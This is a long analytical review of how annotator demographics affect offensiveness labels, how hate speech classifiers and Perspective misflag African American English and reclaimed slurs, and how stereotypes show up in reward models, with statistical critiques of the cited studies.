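For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited Prolific workers who matched the US population in sex, age and race. In one of four tasks, 262 people each rated the offensiveness of about 50 Reddit comments on a scale from 1 to 5. Pei and Jurgens favoured borderline comments, where they expected background to matter most. After allowing for differences between comments, Black participants rated them 0.29 points higher than White participants did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them about half a point higher than people aged 25 to 29. Men's and women's ratings didn't differ significantly.

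Education made no significant difference to these ratings, but it did in other tasks. People with degrees gave the same emails slightly lower politeness ratings than people who had only finished high school did. Those with graduate degrees were also somewhat better at finding the answer to a question in a passage, a task that is supposed to have right answers.

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) had 1,096 unpaid volunteers from 87 countries relabel 600 examples from two existing datasets. Half the examples came from Dynahate, a hate speech dataset, and half from a dataset about whether actions are socially acceptable. The researchers averaged each demographic group's labels for each example and correlated the averages with the original labels. For Dynahate, the correlation was 0.69 for White volunteers, 0.56 for Black volunteers and 0.43 for Latino volunteers. Santy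 and colleagues concluded that the datasets align best with Western, White, college-educated and younger people, and that datasets tend to match the people who labelled them.

The racial ranking may reflect the size of the groups more than their opinions. White volunteers supplied about six labels per Dynahate example and Black volunteers about one. An average of six labels is less noisy than a single label, so it correlates better with almost any other measure. If people share the same underlying views, the correlation is proportional to the square root of nα / (1 + (n − 1)α), where n is the number of labels averaged and α is the agreement between individuals. With the White volunteers' agreement of 0.44, a correlation of 0.69 for six labels would fall to about 0.50 for one label even if race made no difference, and the Black volunteers' correlation was higher than 0.50.

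The difference by language is harder to attribute to noise. Native English speakers' averages had a correlation of 0.70 with Dynahate's labels, compared with 0.46 for everyone else. If noise were the only cause, the correlation would fall only to between 0.55 and 0.62, depending on which group's agreement is used in the formula.

Pei and Jurgens report a similar comparison, with the same weakness. White participants' average ratings correlated at 0.66 with the Reddit comments' original scores, and Black and Asian participants' at about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens infer that the original annotators were probably White. But if six White people and one Black person rated each comment, roughly as in a representative sample, the extra noise in a single person's rating would be enough to lower the correlation from 0.66 to about 0.42.

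Correlations also don't capture a constant gap between groups' ratings, which is the difference that matters most when the annotator pool is unbalanced. If one group rated every comment a point higher than another, both groups' ratings would have the same correlation with the original labels.

### Counting people instead of labels

The 0.29-point gap between Black and White participants doesn't depend on correlations, but it rests on few people. The 13,036 ratings came from 262 participants, and a representative sample of that size includes only about 35 who are Black. Some people rate more strictly than others, and if a few strict raters happened to be among those 35, each of them raised the group's average through 50 ratings.

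A statistical model can allow for this with random intercepts, which give each comment or each person a starting level of their own:

rating = overall average + comment's level + person's level + effect of the person's group + error

The model uses intercepts for comments to account for those that everyone rates higher, and intercepts for annotators to account for those who rate everything higher. A group difference then counts as significant only if it is larger than could easily arise by chance from who happened to be in each group.

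Pei and Jurgens used intercepts for comments but not for annotators. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reran the analysis with and without annotator intercepts. The table compares three groups' ratings with those of Asian participants.

| Group | Comment intercepts only | Comment and annotator intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.18 (standard error 0.04, p < 0.001) | 0.19 (standard error 0.16, p = 0.24) |
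| White | -0.11 (standard error 0.04, p = 0.005) | -0.10 (standard error 0.13, p = 0.46) |
| Hispanic | -0.41 (standard error 0.08, p < 0.001) | -0.40 (standard error 0.28, p = 0.16) |

The estimates hardly change, but the standard errors become about 3.5 times as large, and none of the demographic effects remains significant. This means that 50 ratings from one person provided about as much information about their group as one rating each from four of its members would have.

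This removes the evidence that these groups differ from Asian participants, but it doesn't show that the groups agree. The 95% confidence interval for Black compared with Asian participants now runs from about 0.13 points lower to 0.50 points higher, and 262 people are too few to tell whether the true difference is zero or half a point. The estimated gap between Black and White participants is still 0.29 points, but Maurer and colleagues didn't test it directly.

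Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022) had earlier guarded against the same mistake in another way. In *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, they compared men's and women's labels in four datasets, which covered emotions in headlines, word similarity, sentiment and natural language inference. They randomly reassigned people to two groups up to 10,000 times, keeping each person's labels together, and checked how often the random groups differed more than the men and women had. The difference was significant only for sentiment, where men used "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often. Women agreed with other women no more than with men.

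Some of these null results are stronger evidence than others. The word similarity data came from more than 350 people, and the word pairs included associations typical of men or of women, which should have made a gender difference easier to find. The headlines were labelled by only three men and three women. Six people can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even if the split by gender had produced the largest difference, there would have been a one in ten probability of that happening by chance. None of the four tasks involved judging whether a text was offensive.

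Some demographic effects can remain after intercepts for tweets and annotators are added to a model. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analysed labels for sexism in English and Spanish tweets. In a simple model, every demographic characteristic mattered. After adding the intercepts, gender and age no longer mattered, but some differences by ethnicity, education and region remained. For example, annotators living in Africa were much less likely than those living in Europe to call a tweet sexist.

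The paper also mistakenly attributes about 8% of the variation in labels to demographics. In its model, that 8% is the error left over after subtracting the variation between tweets, languages and annotators.

### Who reacts to what

Maurer and colleagues then analysed four datasets of harmful language using models that gave each text and each annotator its own intercept. They included up to 19 annotator characteristics, many features of the wording, and interactions, which show whether one characteristic matters more in combination with another. Their method pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero, and they counted an effect only if its 90% interval excluded zero.

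They analysed two of the datasets in full, Pei and Jurgens's Reddit data and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which had 1,385 annotators after filtering. In neither dataset did any annotator characteristic have a detectable effect on its own, but some interactions did. In the Reddit data, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. In the hate speech corpus, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Analysing age alone would average out these opposite patterns.

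The other two datasets were large enough to test whether findings repeat. Maurer and colleagues split the 4,309 annotators of D3CODE, an international dataset of online comments, into two similar halves. The importance people place on protecting others from harm, a moral value, was the only characteristic that showed an effect on its own in both groups. About half of all the effects found in one group also appeared in the other. One of the interactions was that women tended to give higher ratings to comments containing slurs related to prostitution.

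The fourth dataset is a collection of social media comments with nearly 11,000 annotators. In all three subsets analysed, the only characteristics independently linked to labelling differences were whether the person was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Someone who wants a comment removed will usually call it toxic, so this result explains little about why people disagree.

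The four analyses suggest that values and reactions to particular content matter more than age, gender or race alone, which fits the earlier evidence on annotators' beliefs. However, as Maurer and colleagues acknowledge, the method makes small effects hard to detect. Their model of the Reddit data estimated 455 effects from 262 people, so it could easily have missed a real difference of 0.2 points between groups.

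### Predicting one person's labels

Another way to measure how much demographics matter is to test whether they help a model predict individual labels. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, did this with toxicity labels from 5,002 people. Their basic model had a separate component for each annotator. They added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation, then repeated the test after shuffling people between the groups at random. Models with the real groups never predicted labels significantly better than models with shuffled ones. For example, the score on women's labels was 62.2 out of 100 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled ones.

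The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Even if White annotators flag tweets in AAE more often on average, a particular White annotator may not. The experiment was unlikely to show much benefit from adding demographics, though, because the model had already been trained on about 17 labels by each person. If those labels show that someone is strict, the fact that they belong to a slightly stricter group adds little to the prediction.

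*Beyond Demographics* tests how well Llama 3 8B predicts a person's labels when demographics are the only information it is given about them. The model was trained on five datasets, including ratings of offensiveness, politeness and the safety of chatbot conversations. Age, gender, race and education slightly improved predictions for people whose other labels were in the training data. Most of the improvement came from people with a unique combination of characteristics, which the model could use to identify them. For people with no labels in the training data, the same information made almost no difference.

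Neither study tested whether changing the pool of annotators would change average or majority labels, and Orlikowski and colleagues say their study can't show this. A characteristic that barely helps predict one person's label can still affect the average of a thousand people's labels.

### Baseline, shift and residual

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain how both can be true by dividing a judgment into three parts:

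label = baseline + group shift + individual residual

The label is 1 if the person finds the text offensive and 0 if they don't. The baseline is the share of a broad pool of people who would find it offensive. The shift is how far that share differs from the baseline among people with a given demographic profile, and the residual is whatever the profile doesn't explain.

Suppose 40% of a broad pool would flag a comment, compared with 52% of a certain group, a shift of 12 points. If a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, the label of a group member who flags the comment is 0.40 + 0.12 + 0.48, and the label of one who doesn't is 0.40 + 0.12 - 0.52. The last number in each sum is the person's difference from the group average. It is about four times the size of the shift in both cases, so knowing the group helps little in guessing either person's answer.

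When many members' labels are averaged, positive and negative residuals cancel out. If the residuals are independent, the variance of their average is about 0.25/n, where 0.25 is the variance for one person and n is the number of people. The average residual therefore has a typical size of about 0.5/√n.

| Group members averaged | Variance of the average residual | Typical size | Group shift |
|---|---|---|---|
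| 1 | 0.25 | 50 points | 12 points |
| 25 | 0.01 | 10 points | 12 points |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 5 points | 12 points |
| 2,500 | 0.0001 | 1 point | 12 points |

The shift stays at 12 points because every member's label includes it. With one person, it is too small to distinguish from the noise, but with 100 people it is more than twice as large as the noise.

Wang and colleagues then measured how much demographics explain people's disagreement about the same text. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement in D3CODE, 2.6% in Pei and Jurgens's Reddit data, or 1.7% in DICES, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

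Figures this small are compatible with sizeable differences between groups. If two equally large groups label a text that divides the whole pool evenly, and one group flags it 59% of the time and the other 41%, two members of the same group agree only about 3 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. A share of 6.2% would correspond to a gap of about 25 points between the groups, rather than the 18 in this example.

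Wang and colleagues also tested the idea on language models, asking them to predict annotators' labels with and without demographic profiles. Across nine models prompted without further training, accuracy in predicting individual annotators' labels stayed at about 59%. The correlation between the predicted and actual share of annotators who found a text offensive rose from 0.43 to 0.53 with profiles, and to 0.54 when the models also reasoned about them. Wang and colleagues conclude that averaging across annotators reveals a demographic signal that is hidden by noise at the individual level.

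Part of that improvement may come simply from variation in the model's answers. A model given only the text receives the same input for every annotator, so its predicted share tends towards 0% or 100%. Adding profiles makes the answers vary, and their average can be close to 40% even if the model is wrong about which people object. Shuffling the profiles, as Orlikowski and colleagues did with groups, would show how much of the gain depends on accurate demographics. When Wang and colleagues tested whether models could predict which way a group would depart from its usual tendency on a particular text, the best approach beat chance by less than four percentage points.

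### What an unbalanced pool does to the labels

None of these studies replaced one annotator pool with another, so the effect on labels has to be calculated from the differences between groups. The average rating changes by the gap between two groups multiplied by the change in their shares of the pool. With the 0.29-point gap in the Reddit data, going from an all-White pool to one that is half Black would raise the average by 0.14 points on the five-point scale. Crowdworkers tend to be young, and replacing half of a pool of people in their late twenties with people in their early sixties would raise it by about 0.25 points.

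Both gaps are uncertain, because Pei and Jurgens's model didn't account for some people rating more strictly than others, and Maurer and colleagues compared these groups only with a reference group, not with each other. The racial gap has some independent support. In the earlier study of 641 Americans who rated the same 15 posts, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 0.26 points more offensive than White participants did.

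For yes-or-no labels, Wang and colleagues' percentages give a rough upper range for the effect of changing who is in the pool. Suppose again that there are two groups of equal size and that a text divides the pool evenly. The largest percentages in the three datasets correspond to gaps of 13 to 25 points between the groups' rates of flagging the text. If one group grew from half to three-quarters of the pool, the percentage of annotators flagging the text would change by three to six points. The chance that a majority of five independent annotators would flag it would change by roughly twice as much, or six to twelve points. The change would be smaller for texts on which most people agree.

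These shifts would add up over a whole dataset only if they went in the same direction from text to text. Wang and colleagues' percentages include both upward and downward shifts, which would largely cancel in the dataset's average. A consistent shift would be a social bias if it were larger for texts by or about a particular group, such as tweets in AAE, but a pool that rates everything 0.14 points higher treats all authors alike. The interactions that Maurer and colleagues found are therefore more relevant to social bias than an overall difference between old and young annotators, although they are harder to reproduce.

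Individual differences average out only if there are enough individuals. In the 1/n calculation, n is the number of people, so collecting more labels from the same few people doesn't cancel out their personal strictness. The standard errors in Maurer and colleagues' reanalysis imply that people's average ratings in the Reddit data had a standard deviation of a little over half a point, nearly twice the gap between Black and White participants. Two pools of ten people with identical demographics would therefore typically differ by about a quarter of a point, and two pools of 200 by about 0.05 points. Balancing the demographics of ten annotators does little to make their labels representative, but in a pool of several hundred, the balance between groups can matter more than which individuals took part.

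## What models learn from crowdsourced labels

Most of the harm from an unbalanced annotator pool comes through the models that developers train on its labels. Researchers have tested many such models and found that most treat dialects or social groups differently. It is harder to establish whether a model reproduced or amplified the bias in its data, and whether that bias came from the annotators at all.

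### False positives for African American English

In their 2019 study, Sap and colleagues first measured the correlation between dialect and labels in two Twitter datasets. They used a program to estimate, from each tweet's words, the probability that the tweet was in African American English (AAE). The probability of AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta dataset. Its correlations with the labels for hate speech were much weaker, at -0.06 in the Davidson dataset and 0.14 in the Founta dataset.

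Sap and colleagues then trained a small neural network on each dataset. They tested each network on held-out tweets from its own dataset and on two outside collections. One has 56 million tweets with estimated dialects, and the other has 5.4 million tweets by survey participants who had reported their race.

| Test | Davidson data: AAE or Black author | Davidson data: White-aligned or White author | Founta data: AAE or Black author | Founta data: White-aligned or White author |
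|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives on held-out tweets | 46.3% | 9.0% | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Average probability of a flag, tweets sorted by dialect | 38.7% | 18.5% | 24.6% | 11.4% |
| Average probability of a flag, tweets sorted by author's race | 20.0% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 7.4% |

The classifier flags a tweet when it labels it "offensive" in the Davidson data or "abusive" in the Founta data. The false positive rate is the share of tweets with any other label in the dataset that the classifier flagged.

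The 46.3% false positive rate covers only the AAE test tweets that workers had not labelled "offensive", which were about 8% of the total. The published error rates and the classifier's accuracy imply this share, because every misclassified tweet is a false positive for exactly one label. The 8% includes tweets that workers had labelled as hate speech and the classifier labelled as merely offensive, so the 46.3% does not show that the classifier flagged nearly half of all harmless AAE tweets. The Founta figures are better evidence of harm to innocent authors, because harmless tweets far outnumber hateful ones in that dataset. There, the false positive rate was nearly six times as high for AAE tweets as for White-aligned ones.

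Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem. The Davidson classifier labeled 94.3% of AAE tweets correctly, but only 87.5% of White-aligned ones. Because 92% of the AAE tweets were labeled offensive in the dataset, the classifier could call almost all of them offensive and make few mistakes.

By the same arithmetic, the classifier labeled about 94% or 95% of the AAE tweets offensive, compared with the workers' 92%. It amplified the skew by only two or three percentage points, so most of the skew was already in the data. It is unclear whether the gap between dialects also grew, because the published rates are rounded too heavily to give a reliable figure for White-aligned tweets. The outside collections have no labels for offensiveness, so they can't show whether the classifiers inherited the bias or amplified it. They do show that the classifiers' tendency carried over to tweets that nobody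 had selected for their vocabulary.

### Whether keyword sampling created the link

Crowdworkers may not be the main cause of the correlation between African American English (AAE) and offensive labels. Every tweet in the Davidson dataset contains a term from a list of hate speech words, and such lists mix slurs with words that have everyday meanings. If AAE tweets mostly entered the dataset because of a reclaimed slur, and White-aligned tweets because of an ambiguous word such as "trash", workers who applied the same standard to everyone would still label the AAE tweets offensive more often. A classifier trained on those labels would have hardly any examples of harmless AAE and could learn to treat the dialect's other words and spellings as signs of offence.

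Thomas Davidson, who led the work on the original dataset, later raised this problem in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019). He and his co-authors explain that African American English (AAE) is over-represented in that dataset because some listed terms that AAE speakers use were more common on Twitter than other listed terms. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five datasets, then applied all five classifiers to tweets by people who wrote mostly in AAE and people who wrote mostly in White-aligned English.

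| Who labelled the training data | Flag | AAE tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (Davidson dataset) | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Crowdworkers (Davidson dataset) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Crowdworkers (Founta dataset) | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Crowdworkers (Founta dataset) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
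| Researchers (racism and sexism) | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Researchers (racism and sexism) | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Researchers (harassment) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

To see how much depended on particular words, they repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained the n-word in its "-a" spelling, and then only tweets that contained the b-word. Most gaps shrank, and some reversed. Among tweets with the n-word, the Davidson classifier labelled 58% of the AAE tweets as hate speech and 42% as offensive, compared with 65% and 35% of the White-aligned tweets.

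Davidson and colleagues conclude that the disparities tend to persist. But adding the two negative categories together shows that the classifier flagged more than 99% of tweets containing the n-word in both dialects. Dialect influenced which negative label these tweets received but had almost no effect on whether they received one. The Founta classifier showed the same pattern, as did both classifiers on tweets containing the b-word.

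These two words explain only part of the gap, though. The Davidson classifier flagged about 22% of all AAE tweets and 8% of White-aligned ones, a difference of 14 percentage points. The n-word appears in 2.25% of the AAE tweets and 0.15% of the White-aligned ones, and the b-word in 1.7% and 0.5%. Even if no tweet contained both words, they would account for just over three points, about a quarter of the difference. The rest must come from other words, which could be swearwords or inoffensive features of the dialect. Davidson and colleagues did not examine which words the classifiers relied on.

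The Founta dataset partly tests the sampling explanation. Founta and colleagues say most of its tweets are a random sample, yet AAE is almost as strongly correlated with abuse as in the Davidson data. However, about a third of the released tweets are labeled "abusive" or "hateful", while Founta and colleagues put the true rate on Twitter at 0.1% to 3%, depending on the type of abuse. Either the released tweets are less random than the description suggests, or workers flagged ordinary tweets very freely. Nearly half of those workers were in Venezuela, and Davidson and colleagues question whether they all knew English well enough for the job.

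The method of identifying AAE may also exaggerate the link. It relies on word frequencies, so the n-word can raise both a tweet's AAE score and its chance of being flagged. Sorting tweets by their authors' reported race avoids this problem, and the gap on outside tweets then falls from about twofold to 1.5-fold. The gap would probably have shrunk somewhat anyway, because many Black authors write in AAE only sometimes or not at all.

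Even a twofold gap is evidence of bias only if neither dialect is more toxic on average, as Sap and colleagues assume. They say that testing this assumption would require a deep understanding of norms about profanity. Davidson and colleagues expect White-aligned tweets to contain more racism, since African Americans are so often its targets. Which dialect is more offensive in general depends on the definition of offensiveness. AAE tweets will be more offensive on average if the n-word is offensive whoever uses it, but much of the difference disappears if the word is harmless between friends. Workers who saw only the text could hardly apply this more lenient definition, because they didn't know who was talking to whom.

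Sampling and labelling probably both contributed to the 0.42 correlation, but nobody has measured how much each accounts for. Sap and colleagues' priming experiment suggests that labels for AAE tweets depend partly on what workers know about the author. A direct test would be to have AAE speakers relabel the Davidson tweets, then train the same classifier on each set of labels.

### Labels by activists and trained assistants

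Crowdworkers labelled only two of the five datasets that Davidson and colleagues tested. The classifier trained on activists' labels flagged AAE tweets for sexism twice as often as White-aligned tweets, and the classifiers trained on researchers' labels also flagged AAE tweets more often for sexism or harassment. The one exception was racism, which was rare in both groups of tweets, and most of the racist training examples were anti-Muslim. Davidson and colleagues conclude that activists may be prone to similar biases to academics and crowdworkers.

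The ratios are somewhat higher for the crowdsourced datasets, at 1.8 to 2.7 compared with 1.4 to 2.0 for the others (excluding racism). This is weak evidence that crowdworkers are more biased than other annotators, because the datasets also differ in their tweets and categories. Both crowdsourced datasets drew on the same large list of hate speech terms, while the others used small sets of keywords that researchers had chosen. The activists relabelled 2,876 tweets that researchers had already labelled, which would allow a fairer comparison of those two groups, but Davidson and colleagues trained on each dataset as a whole.

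*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023), first released as a preprint in 2021, also involves trained labellers. It follows stereotypes from individual labels to a finished dataset and then to trained classifiers.

In the first stage, a survey of 857 Americans, participants labelled slightly more posts as hate speech when they considered the group in question more competent. Each extra point on the eight-point competence scale was also associated with about 25% lower odds of disagreeing with other participants about a post. Ratings of the group's warmth made no detectable difference to labelling or disagreement. The researchers suggest that people are more alert to attacks on groups they respect.

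The finished dataset contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen psychology research assistants labelled them after studying a coding manual and passing a test on about 30 messages. This time the measure of stereotypes was how closely Wikipedia's language associates each group's name with words for competence or warmth. Posts that mentioned groups with higher competence scores were less likely to be labelled hate speech, the reverse of the earlier pattern. The assistants also disagreed less about those posts, as the survey participants had.

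Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues offer two explanations for the reversal. The assistants were mostly young, educated and liberal, and their training stressed the harm that hate speech does to marginalised groups, so they may have been especially alert to attacks on groups that others look down on. Alternatively, Gab's users may have attacked those groups more often. The survey used seven posts about each group, chosen because the original labellers disagreed about them, whereas the full dataset reflects whatever people posted. The dataset therefore contains a stereotyped pattern that crowdworkers had no part in creating, but the pattern may reflect the posts more than the assistants' judgment.

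In the last stage, the researchers trained three kinds of classifier 100 times each, every time on a random 80% of the dataset. Two started from the pretrained language models BERT and RoBERTa, and the third used only word counts. All three wrongly flagged more posts about groups that Wikipedia's language associates with incompetence or coldness. The BERT classifiers flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual" but hardly any that mentioned "Buddhist".

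The preprint also linked these stereotypes to missed hate speech, but that finding is less certain. In the published version, the BERT and word-count classifiers missed more hate speech about groups associated with incompetence, while the RoBERTa classifiers missed slightly more about groups associated with competence.

The classifiers' errors were measured against the assistants' own majority labels, so the classifiers didn't merely copy those labels. They treated the name of a group as a sign of hatred even in posts that the assistants had judged harmless. The study doesn't report how far missed hate speech offset these false alarms, so it's unclear whether the classifiers amplified the stereotyped pattern overall. The results are also less certain than the number of predictions makes them look. Each kind of classifier made half a million predictions, but repeated training meant that these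 covered only 27,665 posts, each tested about 20 times.

The word-count classifier had no pretraining from which to absorb stereotypes, yet it showed the same pattern of false positives, so the labelled posts must be enough to produce that pattern. Its link with competence was weaker, with a coefficient of -0.09 compared with -0.15 for RoBERTa and -0.23 for BERT. Pretraining may have strengthened the link in those two models, although the word-count classifier also performed worse in general.

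### How a reward model's bias reaches a chatbot

Developers of chatbots mostly collect a different kind of label. People compare two answers and choose the better one, and a reward model learns to score answers so as to predict such choices. In the standard method, the predicted probability that a person chooses answer A over answer B is

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)),

where a and b are the two scores. If A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time.

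Developers then train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers without straying too far from its original behaviour. In theory, this multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by exp(β(a - b)), where a and b are the answers' scores and β sets how strongly the scores count. Suppose a chatbot already gives a stereotyped answer 60% of the time and a neutral one 40% of the time, odds of 1.5. If the reward model favours the stereotype enough to double the odds to 3, the trained chatbot gives the stereotyped answer 75% of the time. A small bias in the scores can therefore amplify one that the chatbot already had. The main studies of social bias in reward models measure only the scores, without training a chatbot on them, so this amplification remains largely untested.

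### Dialect, opinions and stereotypes in reward models

*Rejected Dialects* tested 17 open reward models on African American English (AAE). The researchers used a rule-based program to translate the prompts and answers in 1,843 comparisons from RewardBench, the standard test of reward models. All 17 models agreed less often with the original choices after translation. Agreement fell by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. When a prompt asked in mainstream English for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal higher than an answer giving the number, but it reversed that ranking in the AAE version.

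The models also scored the AAE versions of answers lower than the originals, even when the prompt was in AAE. But the program that generated the AAE versions produced odd spellings such as "uploat", and AAE speakers had rated the naturalness of its spelling changes at only 3 out of 5. The lower scores may therefore reflect the strange text more than the dialect. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, mostly from Twitter, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the AAE version higher and two showed no significant difference. This test is also limited, because reward models normally score replies to a prompt and the tweets had no prompts.

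The researchers suggest that a lack of African American English (AAE) in the preference data explains part of the fall in accuracy. If so, that part comes from the texts annotators were given to compare rather than from their judgments. Testing equally unusual spellings that don't belong to any dialect would show how much of the effect is specific to AAE.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven older open models with 60 demographic groups on opinion survey questions. Elle converted each model's scores for the possible answers to a question into percentages and measured how close these were to each group's answers. Some models matched people much better than others overall, but the ranking of groups by closeness was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education.

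This result would be surprising if reward models simply reflected crowdworkers, who tend to be young and, in some samples, unusually well educated. The measure may be part of the reason. A reward model that gives every answer a similar score produces nearly equal percentages, so it will seem closest to whichever group is most divided. Several models could then rank the groups alike without having learned anyone's views. Comparing them with a made-up model that scores all answers equally would test this.

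Elle also used two sets of questions designed to reveal stereotypes, and the models' results varied widely. Some models scored stereotyped sentences highest, while others were about as likely to favour a sentence unrelated to the context, which suggests that they couldn't do the task well enough for their scores to reveal a stereotype. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group had little effect on how well it matched that group's opinions.

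In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models and examined five strong ones in detail. On StereoSet, a collection of paired stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, all five scored the stereotyped sentence higher more often than not when the pair was about gender, and four did so for occupations. For race and religion, the models mostly favoured the anti-stereotyped sentence. With only 78 pairs about religion, the religion result was statistically clear for just one model.

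An average over all the pairs hides how much a model's preference for stereotypes varies by topic. Skywork-8B, one of the most widely downloaded reward models, favoured the stereotyped sentence in 64% of the pairs about gender and 58% of those about occupations, but in only 43% of those about race and 40% of those about religion. Over all the pairs the figure was 51%, which looks almost neutral.

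Of the 16 models in the larger group that were built specifically as reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured anti-stereotypes. On race, seven favoured stereotypes and seven favoured anti-stereotypes. The seven that favoured anti-stereotypes were the highest-ranked on RewardBench, so avoiding racial stereotypes seems to be typical of leading models, not of reward models in general.

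WinoGender, another test of gender bias, gave different results. It uses sentences about people in various occupations that differ only in the pronoun. ArmoRM-8B treated "he" and "she" almost equally, but on StereoSet it favoured gender stereotypes in about two-thirds of the pairs, more often than the other four models. Skywork-8B scored the male version higher in 73% of WinoGender's pairs, while two of the other models tended to score the female version higher. Ghazaryan and Dönmez infer that this kind of gender preference varies between training runs and doesn't come from anything the preference datasets share. The tests also measure different things. A model that always scored "she" higher would have a strong gender preference without associating women with any particular job.

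Avoiding stereotypes can also make a model less useful. InternLM2-7B, which avoided them the most of the five models, scored an irrelevant sentence above a sensible but stereotyped one in 56% of pairs, while the other four favoured the sensible sentence in 87% to 95%. When the prompt included an explicit instruction to continue the text, InternLM2-7B behaved much like the others and slightly favoured stereotypes overall, so its apparent fairness depended heavily on the prompt's wording.

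### Preference labels or pretraining

A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. Any stereotype in its scores could come from that text, from the people who compared answers, or both. Developers sometimes also use preferences generated by AI rather than by crowdworkers.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for pretraining as a source of bias. It first examined ten leading reward models built on two families of language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models based on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those based on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "friends".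 For two models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for the Llama-based model and "Love" for the Gemma-based one.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped. With another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove the gap. The gap between Qwen, a third model family, and the other two remained even with that many comparisons.

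Only the starting model differed, so the remaining difference must come from it. Both models had already been further trained to follow instructions, which might have caused the difference, but the researchers found the same contrast in versions that had only been pretrained. This design is stronger than any of the comparisons between existing reward models, where the starting model, preference data and training method all vary together.

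However, the experiment concerns freedom and friendship, not stereotypes about social groups. It also detects only biases on which the starting models differ. If Llama and Gemma had both learned the stereotype that nurses are women, and annotators reinforced it, the two reward models would agree and the comparison would miss the bias. The experiment also does not suggest that preference labels are unimportant, since the same labels moved the two models towards each other.

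Ghazaryan and Dönmez's results are also consistent with pretraining influencing social bias. Across the 24 models with published RewardBench scores, those with higher scores tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more, but this link disappeared when they compared models within the same family. A model's family therefore predicted its stereotypes better than its benchmark score did. But developers who build on the same family may also reuse each other's preference data. Three of the five models in the detailed analysis, for example, were built on Llama, and one of those three used preference data derived from the Skywork collection.

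Evidence that pretraining affects reward models' values is currently stronger than evidence that annotators' social biases affect them, mainly because researchers have tested pretraining in a controlled experiment. A similar experiment on annotators would train two reward models from the same language model and on the same pairs of answers, but a different pool of annotators would choose the preferred answers for each. If the two reward models then scored differently on StereoSet, the annotators would be the cause.

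### Moderation of reclaimed language

Missing context affects everyday moderation through Perspective, a tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores how toxic a comment is. Its developers trained it on labels from crowdworkers who saw only the text. In 2019, Sap and colleagues reported that it gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English (AAE), a score of 95%. This comparison doesn't assume anything about which dialect is more toxic on average, though a single word is responsible for the difference.

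In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied slurs that some members of the targeted groups now use among themselves. They collected 100 posts for each of three words: the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (the slur for gay men). For each set, six to nine members of the relevant community decided whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech. They answered twice, once supposing that the post's author belonged to the community and once supposing that the author didn't.

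The researchers compared Perspective's score for attacks on identity in a post with the share of people who would report that post. The table shows the average difference, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Word | Author assumed to be in the community | Author assumed to be outside it |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's scores differed from what Black annotators wanted by an average of 0.14 when the author wasn't Black and 0.42 when the author was. Perspective scored almost all of these posts at 0.40 or higher, including friendly ones. Only six people judged each post, so chance alone could produce an average difference of up to about 0.16. This means 0.14 is close to the best match the study could have found. The same chance variation affects the judgments about Black authors, but it is far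 too small to explain the difference of 0.42.

Perspective failed in a different way on the f-word, matching neither set of judgments well. It gave a high score to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once that used the word in its British slang sense. Results for the b-word, which is now common in mainstream speech, were better and depended less on the author.

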